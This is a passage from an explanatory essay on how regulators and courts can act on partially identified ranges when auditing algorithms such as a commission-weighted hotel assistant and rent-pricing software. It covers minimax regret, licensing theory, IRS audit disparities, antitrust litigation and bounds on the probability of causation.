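| A return visit is never a loss | At most 1 | 0–73% |
| Second environment, with d shifting by at most 0.6 | −2 to 0 | 12–50% |
| The shift was at most 0.3 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 18–38% |
| There was no shift | −1 | 27% |

Most of the narrowing comes from the second environment. A reader who accepts a shift of up to 0.6 can already conclude that the assistant would recommend the cheap hotel to these travellers no more than half the time. The single figure of 27% requires the strongest assumption, and the main evidence for that assumption might be the operator's own version history. The auditor should give that evidence next to the figure, so that a reader who distrusts the operator can rely on the previous row instead. With a finite sample, each row also needs a confidence set.

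Layers also help when new evidence contradicts an assumption. Suppose the auditor observes a third environment, where a cheap recommendation raises the chance of a return by 30 points, and the assistant recommends the cheap hotel 70% of the time. With no shift, the figure would have been 55%. If d never moved more than 0.3 from its original value, no value of V fits all three observations, so the last two rows fail. The row that allows a shift of 0.6 still fits, and the new observation narrows its range for the original d to between −0.9 and 0.

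## How a regulator can act on a range

A regulator doesn't need to narrow a range if the same action is best at every value inside it, as when the hotel assistant's whole range lay above the permitted weight on commission.

One option can also be better than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the harm from a pricing system is between 10 and 30. One remedy costs 4 and removes half the harm, for a total loss of 9 to 19. Another costs 6 and removes 40% of the harm, for a total loss of 12 to 24. These ranges overlap, but the first remedy is better whatever the harm is, because it costs less and removes more of the harm. Decision theorists say that the first remedy dominates the second.

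Kasy's *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* examines when bounds on the effects of policies are enough to rank them. Its example is Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned schoolchildren to small or large classes, although some then switched. Random assignment alone wasn't enough to rank the alternatives, but stronger assumptions about how children switched and how class size affects scores made some rankings possible. Smaller classes for everyone were an improvement even for a policymaker who cared only about the highest scores. Moving teachers towards poorer children clearly helped if the goal was to raise low scores, but its effect on high scores was ambiguous. Whether a range is narrow enough to rank policies can therefore depend on the policymaker's goal.

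### When the range crosses the threshold

Suppose an intervention costs 3 and would stop a harm of between 1 and 4. The regulator should intervene if the harm is above 3 and wait if it is below, but the evidence is consistent with either. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes three criteria for such choices.

A regulator who is willing to assign a probability to each possible harm can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. These probabilities are called a prior. If every harm from 1 to 4 is equally likely, the average is 2.5 and waiting is better. A regulator whose prior gives an average of 3.2 would intervene. The data can't settle this disagreement, because they are consistent with every value in the range.

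The other two criteria don't require probabilities. The first compares each action's worst-case loss. The second compares decision regret, which is how much more the regulator loses than it would have lost by choosing the best action for the true harm:

decision regret = loss from the chosen action − lowest loss possible at that level of harm.

Minimax decision regret means choosing the action whose largest decision regret is smallest.

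| Action | Loss if harm is 1 | Loss if harm is 4 | Worst-case loss | Largest decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A regulator that minimises worst-case loss would intervene, but one that minimises maximum decision regret would wait. Compared with the better choice, an unnecessary intervention adds 2 to the loss, while a mistaken decision to wait adds only 1.

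If the harm could reach 7, waiting would have a worst-case loss of 7 and a largest decision regret of 4, so both criteria would favour intervening. Minimax decision regret switches from waiting to intervening when the top of the range passes 5. This sensitivity to the top of the range is a weakness, because the top often depends on the most disputable assumption. An operator who persuades the regulator to lower the top from 5.5 to 4.5 changes the decision, even if nobody thought a harm above 4.5 was likely.

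Some regulators can intervene in part of a market. If the harm is between 1 and 7 and the regulator covers a share f of the market, its decision regret is 2f if the harm is 1 and 4(1 − f) if the harm is 7. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

2f = 4(1 − f), so f = 2/3.

The largest decision regret is then about 1.33, compared with 2 for covering the whole market and 4 for waiting. A regulator minimising worst-case loss would still cover the whole market, while one minimising expected loss would cover all of it or none, unless those two options had the same expected loss.

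The calculation assumes that intervening in one part of the market doesn't affect the rest. Pricing algorithms in the same city respond to one another, so a regulator would have to divide the market by city instead of by seller. If it chose the cities at random, comparing them with the other cities could also narrow the range. Sellers in the chosen cities might reasonably complain of unequal treatment, and the calculation ignores that unequal treatment unless the regulator counts it as a loss.

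### Deciding without picking one theory

When several explanations fit the data, researchers often choose one and act as if it were true. Manski argues that a decision maker doesn't need to do this, because the criteria above use the whole range.

Climate policy is one of Manski's examples. Several dozen groups run climate models, and past climate data don't show which model is best. Researchers usually combine the models into a single projection. In a 2021 study, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead kept several credible models separate and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

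Scientists often use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is preferable, to justify choosing one explanation. Manski objects that "simplicity" is vague and that there is no serious basis for believing simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Manski also knows of no work in the philosophy of science on whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. This last point matters most for a regulator. If the simplest model implies a harm of 2 but the true harm is 7, a regulator who trusts the model will wait and lose 4 more than necessary.

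Manski acknowledges that statistical learning theory offers a defence of simplicity. But that theory is about predicting more data of the same kind, so it gives little help in choosing between explanations that predict the same data. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about agents and their opposites, simplicity likewise barely distinguished an objective from its reverse.

Manski also criticises the use of hypothesis tests to make decisions. By convention, a test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true starting hypothesis and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect. These figures have no basis in the theory of testing and don't depend on how much loss each error causes. Suppose the harm is either 1 or 7, and the regulator intervenes only if a test rejects the hypothesis that it is 1. If the harm is 1, the regulator has a 5% chance of intervening unnecessarily and losing 2, so the expected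 decision regret is 0.1. If the harm is 7, a 20% chance of failing to intervene and losing 4 gives an expected decision regret of 0.8. Here the convention allows eight times as much expected loss from failing to act as from acting unnecessarily. Standard tests also compare only two options, while regulators often have more.

Manski's approach still requires a list of possibilities that includes the truth. If the real harm comes from something nobody has thought of, none of the three criteria accounts for it.

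### One number, delay and hidden values

Many advisers believe that officials can't use a range. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) retells a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." At a conference in 1988, the economist Jerry Hausman told Manski, "The client needs a point."

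Manski replies that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask for them, and that there is no reason to think policymakers are less capable. This is only indirect evidence, because predicting with probabilities differs from acting on a range that has none. A better answer is that an official has to make one decision but doesn't need one number to make it. Congress has also received ranges. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office predicted that health-care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, with no margin of error, but for the following decade it gave a range of 0.25% to 0.5% of national income. Manski points out that it makes little sense for uncertainty to appear suddenly after year ten.

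Waiting can also cause losses, which all three criteria count, so a wide range is not in itself a reason to delay. With harm of up to 7, waiting is the worst option under both worst-case loss and minimax decision regret. If waiting is the best option, as it was under minimax decision regret with harm of up to 4, the regulator can set a date to review the decision.

The objection that the choice of criterion hides a value judgement is harder to answer. When the harm was between 1 and 4, the criterion alone determined whether the regulator intervened. Minimax decision regret can also produce a strange result when a new option is added. Suppose the regulator could also sue, with a loss of 4 if the harm is 1 and a loss of 1 if the harm is 4. The largest decision regret from waiting is now 3, because waiting loses 3 more than suing when the harm is 4. The largest regret is still 2 for intervening,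 and it is 3 for suing. The option to sue therefore makes the regulator switch from waiting to intervening, even though the regulator doesn't choose to sue.

Manski accepts that a regulator using these criteria can call its choice only "reasonable", not optimal, and argues that a claim of optimality based on one chosen theory would be fragile. In this approach, society decides what counts as a loss and researchers decide which possibilities are credible, but it remains unclear who should choose the criterion. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing its criterion before the audit and publishing what it would have chosen under the others. Using a single number instead of a range also requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the assumption that produces the number.

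### Steps between approval and a ban

When a range is inconclusive, a regulator can often open an investigation or demand data rather than impose a ban. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, demanded data from companies that personalise prices. Such a demand is worth making only if some possible answer would change the regulator's decision.

How long an answer takes also matters. Suppose the harm over a year is between 1 and 7, intervening for the whole year costs 3, and both build up evenly. A data demand costs 0.2 and reveals the harm exactly. If the answer takes a tenth of the year, the largest decision regret is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, which is better than covering two thirds of the market all year. If the answer takes half the year, the largest regret is 2.2, which is worse than intervening immediately. The regulator can reduce it to about 0.87 by covering two thirds of the market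 until the answer arrives. A slow investigation is therefore a reason to take temporary measures, if the regulator can reverse them cheaply.

Partial approval can limit a system to situations where the uncertainty doesn't matter. If the cap on the hotel assistant's commission weight were 0.7, the range from 0.6 to 0.9 would be inconclusive. But if all the hotels in a search pay the same commission, the assistant ranks them by benefit to the traveller at any weight in that range. The regulator could approve the assistant for those searches. For the others, it could wait for better evidence or give approval conditional on the operator letting an auditor set up test choices between hotels with different commissions.

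### Who should bear the burden of an inconclusive range

An inconclusive range lets a firm carry on if the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, but not if the firm has to show that it complied. Safe tests put the burden of proof on the regulator, since any permitted explanation clears the firm. The pricing audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* divides that burden, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs but not about demand at prices it never tried.

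A regulator has good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever can narrow the range most easily. Suppose the shopping assistant's operator had logged only half of its decisions, rather than 80%, with the same 30% rate of steering among them. The range for the overall share would have been 15% to 65% instead of 24% to 44%. If the regulator bears the burden, the case depends on the lower end, so the operator gains by keeping fewer records. Shifting the burden to the operator makes the case depend on the upper end, so missing records count against the operator.

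This argument is weaker when nobody can narrow the range. In the entry game, if the agents had no fixed way of dividing contested markets, neither company's records would show which agent loses more from competition. Putting the burden of proof on one company would then only determine which company loses the dispute. A small firm may also be unable to afford evidence that a large one collects routinely. In these cases, the regulator has a stronger reason to compare the losses from each possible error, where the legal standard of proof allows it.

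### Which rules can firms' own choices enforce?

Some proposals shift the burden by offering firms a bet. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a theoretical version in which an AI provider decides whether to enter a market. The provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only evidence from a sample of outputs. To enter, the provider pays a fee C and chooses a licence that lets it earn between 0 and R, depending on that evidence.

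The regulator wants non-compliant providers to stay out and compliant ones to enter. No licence can therefore give a non-compliant provider expected earnings above the fee, C, and every compliant provider must have at least one licence that gives it expected earnings above C. Suppose the fee is 5 and a licence pays 100 if the system passes a test and nothing otherwise. The test will keep non-compliant providers out if they pass no more than 5% of the time.

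Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve both goals exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. It is closed if any borderline case that non-compliant systems can approach arbitrarily closely also counts as non-compliant.

The convexity requirement follows from how averages work. If a licence earns at most 5 on average for system A and at most 5 for system B, it earns at most 5 on average for a provider that randomly switches between them. So if the rule counts A and B as non-compliant but the mixture as compliant, no licence can attract the mixture while keeping both A and B out. Conversely, when the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex, the regulator can always find a licence that separates a compliant system from all of them.

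Many reasonable rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires a system to be more than 80% accurate for each of two groups. System A is 95% accurate for the first group and 75% for the second, and system B is the reverse. Both systems fail, but if a provider picks one of them at random for each user, with equal odds, the combined system is 85% accurate for each group and passes. The same problem can arise with any checklist where failing one item means failing overall.

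Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a loophole, because the provider hasn't improved either system. It is a loophole if the rule is meant to keep bad models out of use, but not if the rule is meant to guarantee users in each group a certain accuracy, since the mixture provides that accuracy.

A regulator can close the loophole by treating every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant, but this also keeps out some compliant providers. In the example, a system that is 100% accurate for one group and 80% for the other fails, and so does its reverse. An equal mixture of the two is 90% accurate for both groups. The stricter rule would therefore keep out any provider whose average accuracy across the two groups was 90% or less, including one with a single system that was 85% accurate for both. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average, which satisfies the condition,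 but a high score for one group could then offset a low score for the other.

A limit on one average, such as the share of users an assistant steers to more expensive options, is easier to enforce than a rule about its objectives. The theorem doesn't help with such a rule when permitted and forbidden objectives produce the same evidence, because a regulator couldn't use any licence to distinguish them.

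Singh and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and on image classifiers, not deployed services. In one experiment, a model that tended to identify birds by their backgrounds couldn't earn back the fee of 15, while one that relied on backgrounds less reached the maximum of 250. The theory assumes that providers know how their systems behave and enter only if they expect to make a profit. It also requires a regulator that can control what providers earn, which is a much stronger power than demanding data.

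### A tax agency faces a range

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had to act on a range for one of its own algorithms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 148 million tax returns from 2014 to test whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Much of the disparity came from a deployed program that selects returns for audit using rules and risk scores.

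The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They assumed that these three are independent among people of the same race. They calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first weights each taxpayer by the estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and uses its slope.

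A small example shows why the two results can be bounds. Half of taxpayers live in area H, where 80% are Black, and half in area L, where 20% are. The agency audits 2.3% of Black taxpayers and 1.3% of others in H, and 2% and 1% in L. The true gap is 1.18 percentage points. An analyst who sees only the overall audit rates, 2.1% in H and 1.2% in L, gets 0.54 points from the weighted method and 1.5 from the line. The weighted method underestimates the gap because it assumes everyone in an area has the same audit risk. The line overestimates it because it attributes the whole difference between the areas to race, although people of the same race also face more audits in H.

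The results are bounds in this order if two conditions hold on average: Black taxpayers must face more audits than others with the same estimated probability, and people with higher estimated probabilities must face more audits than others of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues found support for both conditions among about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race appeared in voter records. Data from six other states gave similar results.

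The estimated gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Sampling error was tiny, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.82 for the lower figure. The assumptions mattered far more, since an earlier method that doesn't use the two conditions couldn't show which group was audited at a higher rate.

The gap was largest, at 1.96 to 2.90 points, among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Among other taxpayers it was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the upper figure is less reliable because the researchers couldn't confirm the second condition for that group.

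Elzayn and colleagues then asked what would happen if the IRS changed the objective of its selection algorithm. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which showed what the agency would have found on returns it doesn't normally check. Public documents describe the main program's purpose as finding people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. The researchers compared that objective with finding the most unpaid tax of any kind, while keeping the number of audits of credit claimants the same. The table uses the weighted method:

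| How the IRS selects credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The new objective would reverse the disparity. Errors about which children a taxpayer can claim were more common on Black claimants' returns, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Audits selected by predicted unpaid tax would also find about $10,200 each, compared with $6,000 for audits selected by predicted excess credits. However, auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the share of these more expensive audits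 would rise from 3% to 93%. If the number of audits stayed the same, total costs would rise almost tenfold, though the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

Deciding whether to act on the disparity was easy because every value in the range was a substantial gap. In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency did not and would not consider race when selecting returns. He also said that further research was needed but that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits (WRVO, 2023). By September, the IRS (2023) had cited the range of "three to five times" and said that its own work had validated the general findings. It announced fewer audits focused on credits, a change to how its risk scores use information about where children live, and two pilots of new selection methods.

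The IRS started 53% fewer audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit in fiscal year 2024 than the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The disparity wasn't the only reason for the cut, which also made it easier to follow a Treasury directive against using new funding to audit more households earning under $400,000.

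TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Whether the agency makes progress can depend on how it measures the disparity. If it had cut all claimants' audit rates in the table by 53%, the gap would have fallen from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, a large improvement, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others, the same ratio as before.

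GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the IRS's regular reviews of its selection program didn't fully examine data and assumptions that could affect fairness, and that some risk scores dated from 2001. One of the pilots, which began in August 2024, tests the study's finding about business income by auditing claimants' business expenses by mail. Even if the pilot succeeds, the IRS may struggle to expand these more expensive audits. Its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 as it lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* from CBS News.

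## Whether a range can establish liability

A regulator can investigate, impose a temporary limit or wait, but a court hearing a claim for damages usually has to find for one side. The claimant loses unless the evidence proves every element of the claim. An auditor's range therefore helps a claimant only if it bears on one of those elements, and many claims don't require proof of an AI's objective.

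### Purpose, agreement and effect

Some claims depend on what a company was trying to do or what it agreed with its competitors, and others on what its conduct or product did to people.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Range that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixing (US) | An agreement between competitors | Profit each seller passed up |
| Intentional discrimination | Action taken because of a protected trait | Weight on that trait |
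| Disparate impact in hiring (US) | A practice with unequal results | Gap in results between groups |
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused harm | Chance that the conduct caused the harm |
| Defective product | A defect that caused harm | Chance that the defect caused the harm |

In cases of price fixing and intentional discrimination, courts ask what people and companies intended or agreed to do. This can differ from the objective that best describes their software, since a company may never have intended what its pricing algorithm learned to do.

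The legal meaning of purpose can also be narrow. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although almost all veterans there were men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect isn't enough. An objective with no weight on sex could produce the same hiring record as one that favours men, so the record alone may not settle such a case.

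Outcomes can prove purpose when no innocent explanation fits them. In 1957 Alabama changed Tuskegee's city boundary from a square to a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and none of its white voters. The Supreme Court said that these facts, if proved, would be close to a mathematical demonstration of an aim to exclude Black voters. An auditor who finds that a hotel assistant's rankings fit no permitted objective makes the same kind of argument.

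### Why high prices don't prove an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. A company that sets a high price on its own doesn't break it, even if it expects competitors to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Under a 1986 ruling, reaching trial also requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

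Price records seldom rule out independent conduct. The simulated sellers that used Q-learning ended up charging prices above the competitive level without any agreement. An auditor with only their prices couldn't have ruled out independent conduct, because the sellers had in fact acted independently.

Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as messages between competitors or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A failed pricing audit and a shortage of close losing bids are evidence of the second kind, because both show that a firm passed up profit. But a firm that keeps its price high for fear of a price war also passes up immediate profit, and US courts don't treat that fear as an agreement. So high learning regret can strengthen a case that has other evidence, but it can't replace that evidence. A regulator would need a different law to penalise high learning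 regret by itself.

Claimants also argue that competitors can reach an agreement through a shared software supplier. This argument has had mixed results. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued over pricing software used on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had licensed the same product separately and could reject its recommendations.

The largest group of cases concerns RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. Renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, alleging that the software let landlords collude. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The case therefore ended without a jury deciding whether the landlords had an agreement.

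Other RealPage cases continue. The company also settled with the federal government, but Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has told a North Carolina court that their claims survive. A jury was due to hear the District of Columbia's case in March 2027, but a judge cancelled the date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

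Some states have changed the rules instead. Since January 2026, a complaint under California's antitrust law has only had to make an agreement plausible, and no longer needs to allege facts that tend to exclude independent conduct. An inconclusive range could help a claimant meet that standard and then obtain the company's documents, though the claimant would still have to prove an agreement at trial.

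New York went further and forbade residential landlords from using technology that lets them fix rents. A claim under such a law depends mainly on what the software does and who uses it, so an auditor would have less need to infer the software's objective. RealPage won a preliminary injunction against the law, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to lift it, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

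### Internal documents and jury verdicts

A company's own documents can show why it built an algorithm when the outcomes are consistent with more than one purpose. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of using an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products on which other shops would follow its price increases, and estimated that Amazon gained more than $1 billion. Amazon replied that it had built the system to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. Under either account, Amazon's prices would sometimes rise and competitors' prices would too. A memo explaining why engineers built the system could show which account is correct.

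Recent trials over social media design reveal less about purpose than they might seem to. *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, which found the companies liable for harming a young woman's mental health, according to *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* (Law360). Meta appealed in July, according to *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Associated Press, 2026).

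Jurors don't publish their reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict whether internal documents, expert testimony or the woman's own history persuaded them. Jurors can also find harm without deciding what the recommendation systems were maximising. The case is therefore weak evidence that a jury would infer an objective from outcome data.

Purpose can still affect how much a company pays for harm. In California, for example, a jury may award punitive damages only if it finds clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

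### Why a range of weights is not a probability

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. Some claims need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court can't tell from an identified set whether any of these standards is met unless the whole set lies on one side of the legal limit.

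The hotel assistant's weight on commission, w, lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the legal limit is 0.7, two thirds of that range is above the limit. This doesn't mean that the probability of a breach is two thirds, because the evidence doesn't show how likely each value in the range is.

A court could treat every value of w as equally likely, which would give a 67% chance of a breach. But it could just as well describe the objective by the ratio of the two weights, w/(1 − w), which runs from 1.5 to 9, with the legal limit at 2.33. If every ratio is equally likely, the chance of a breach is 89%. If w is most likely to be near 0.6, and the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 0.9, the chance is 44% and the claim fails. The assistant's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, so the claimant would need other evidence to justify one of them, such as the weights that similar companies use.

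Confidence levels are also easily mistaken for the probability of a breach. Suppose an audit clears 95% of compliant companies and fails 60% of those in breach. If 20 companies out of 1,000 are in breach, the audit fails 12 of them and 49 compliant ones, so a company that fails has only about a 20% chance of being in breach. If 200 were in breach, the chance would be 75%. A court needs the probability of a breach given all the evidence about one company, and the audit's error rates alone do not provide it.

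### The probability that a product caused a harm

For claims about effect, bounds can apply directly to a probability that the court needs. Tian and Pearl call it the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a person who was exposed to something and then suffered harm would not have suffered it without the exposure.

Suppose a video platform randomly switches autoplay on for some users and off for others. A sleep disorder develops in 30% of the first group and 12% of the second. The percentages come from an example about aspirin and headaches in *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017). The experiment shows that autoplay raises the risk by 18 percentage points, but it can't show what would have happened to any one user under the other setting.

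At one extreme, autoplay protects no one. The 12% who would have had the disorder without autoplay also have it with autoplay, so autoplay caused the disorder in 18 of every 30 affected users, or 60%. At the other extreme, autoplay protects everyone who would have had the disorder without it, perhaps by keeping them away from something worse. Autoplay then caused the disorder in all 30. Both extremes fit the experiment's results, so the probability of causation for an affected user lies between 60% and 100%.

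In general, if the risk is p₁ with exposure and p₀ without it,

1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁,

where a lower limit below 0 becomes 0 and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that these bounds are sharp if there is no confounding, which means that exposed and unexposed people would have faced the same risks under the same conditions. The person in the case must also resemble the people in the study.

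| Risk with exposure | Risk without it | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 60–100% | Yes |
| 18% | 12% | 33–100% | Unresolved |
| 90% | 60% | 33–44% | No |

Exposure multiplies the risk by 1.5 in both the unresolved case and the case where causation is unlikely. The cases differ because the upper limit on the probability of causation falls below 100% only when the risks with and without exposure add up to more than 100%. When a harm is rare, this kind of data can therefore prove that an exposure probably caused it, but never that it probably didn't.

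Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether the relative risk, p₁/p₀, exceeds 2. Above 2, the lower limit on the probability of causation exceeds 50%, so the claimant has met the civil standard if there is no confounding. But Dawid and colleagues point out that a relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out a probability above 50%. In 2002 the English High Court dismissed claims over contraceptive pills after it put the relative risk of blood clots at about 1.7. For a harm this rare, the formula gives a range of 41% to 100%.

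A court can defend the dismissal by assuming that exposure never prevents the harm. The probability then equals the lower limit, which is 60% in the autoplay example and 33% when the risks are 18% and 12%. Data showing that exposure lowers the overall risk would refute this assumption, but data usually can't confirm it. The assumption may be reasonable for a poison, but it is harder to defend for social media, where a feed that keeps one teenager awake might relieve another's loneliness. It also favours the defendant, because it always gives the lowest probability in the range.

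Real exposure also varies in degree, such as by hours of use per day. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single formula for sharp bounds when exposures and outcomes can take several values.

### From groups to one claimant

Even a range entirely above 50% describes people like the claimant rather than the claimant individually. Philip Dawid, David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg argued in 2014 that science usually studies the effects of causes, while courts ask about the causes of effects. An experiment can answer whether autoplay will raise this user's risk, which is a question about an unknown future event. But a court would ask whether autoplay caused this user's disorder, which concerns the relation between two events that have already happened. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best possible data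 on the first question leave some uncertainty about the second.

Judea Pearl replied that combining different kinds of data can narrow the range enough to meet the legal standard. He and Tian constructed a hypothetical lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and then died. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the trial alone gives a lower limit of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug. Of those who did, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't.

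The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the trial, half of patients avoided the drug and 2.8% of those died, which already accounts for the full 1.4%. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug certainly caused this patient's death.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers. The conclusion is also fragile, since the lower limit would fall from 100% to zero if the death rate without the drug were 1.5% instead of 1.4%. Still, the method suits online platforms unusually well, because a platform can both run the experiment and record which features its users choose.

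Information about the claimant can also narrow the range. In an example by Dawid and colleagues, the risks are 36% with exposure and 18% without, so the range is 50% to 100%. Half the people in the study have a certain trait. For them the risks are 60% and 12%, so a claimant with the trait has a range of 80% to 100%. For people without the trait, exposure lowers the risk from 24% to 12%, and their range is 0% to 100%. If the study records the trait, the lower limit rises to 67% even for a claimant whose trait status is unknown.

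Some lawyers object to deciding individual cases on group data. In 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a driver's claim that a bus had forced her off the road. The defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street, but the court wanted evidence that the bus was the defendant's. But a strict requirement for individual evidence would leave many harms from software without a remedy, because a sleep disorder caused by autoplay may look the same as one with another cause.

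Errors can also add up when courts decide many similar claims. Suppose 100 users each bring a claim, and autoplay caused the harm in 60 of them. If the probability that autoplay caused the harm is 60% for each user, all 100 win, and the platform pays for 40 harms it didn't cause. If autoplay caused only 33 of the harms, all 100 lose, including the 33 users it harmed. Awarding each user a share of the loss equal to the probability would avoid both results, but courts mostly award all or nothing. If the range is 33% to 100%, the court would also have to pick a probability within it to set a proportional award.

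### Will a court hear the evidence?

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert may testify. The party offering the expert must show that the evidence will help to decide a disputed fact and that the expert more likely than not applied a reliable method reliably. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges may ask how often the method gives wrong results and whether other researchers have tested, reviewed and accepted it.

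Bounds should do fairly well on these questions, because econometricians have published proofs of the methods and state the assumptions openly. The error rate is a weaker point, because the stated rate for a confidence set doesn't account for the chance that the assumptions are false. An expert on a deployed AI system could partly address this with test results from a similar system whose objective is known.

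A judge might also exclude a range because it doesn't settle the disputed fact. When the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court in 1995, the court rejected the claimants' experts partly because they hadn't shown that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. But one piece of evidence shouldn't have to settle the fact alone. Evidence is relevant under the federal rules if it makes a fact more or less probable, and a claimant with a range of 33% to 100% might complete the case with medical records. The same range could help the claimant challenge a defence expert who says the probability is exactly 33%, by showing that this figure assumes exposure never protects anyone.

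The range must also measure only harm from the conduct at issue in the claim. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a damages model in an antitrust class action because it included harm from conduct that was no longer part of the case. An estimate of the harm from a whole social media app would have the same flaw if the claim concerned only autoplay.

Judges already see a related method in voting-rights cases. Ballots are secret, so experts infer how a group voted from the results in each precinct. If 80% of a precinct's voters are Latino and a candidate wins 70% of its votes, the candidate's support among Latino voters is between 62.5% and 87.5%. Gary King's method of ecological inference, which US courts have often accepted, starts from bounds like these and adds a statistical model to produce an estimate. This shows that judges can work with the underlying arithmetic,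 but it is weaker evidence that they would decide a case on the bounds alone, because the expert usually offers the estimate as well.

### Presumptions and disclosure in Europe

Courts have long had ways to decide cases where the claimant can't prove a fact. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and a pellet hit his eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Neither hunter was more than 50% likely to have caused the injury. The court shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter was liable unless he could prove the shot wasn't his.

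The EU is about to apply similar ideas to software. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces its 1985 rules on defective products, and member states must implement it by 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

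The directive counts software as a product, except for non-commercial free and open-source software. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The claimant doesn't have to prove what the manufacturer intended or what the software was maximising.

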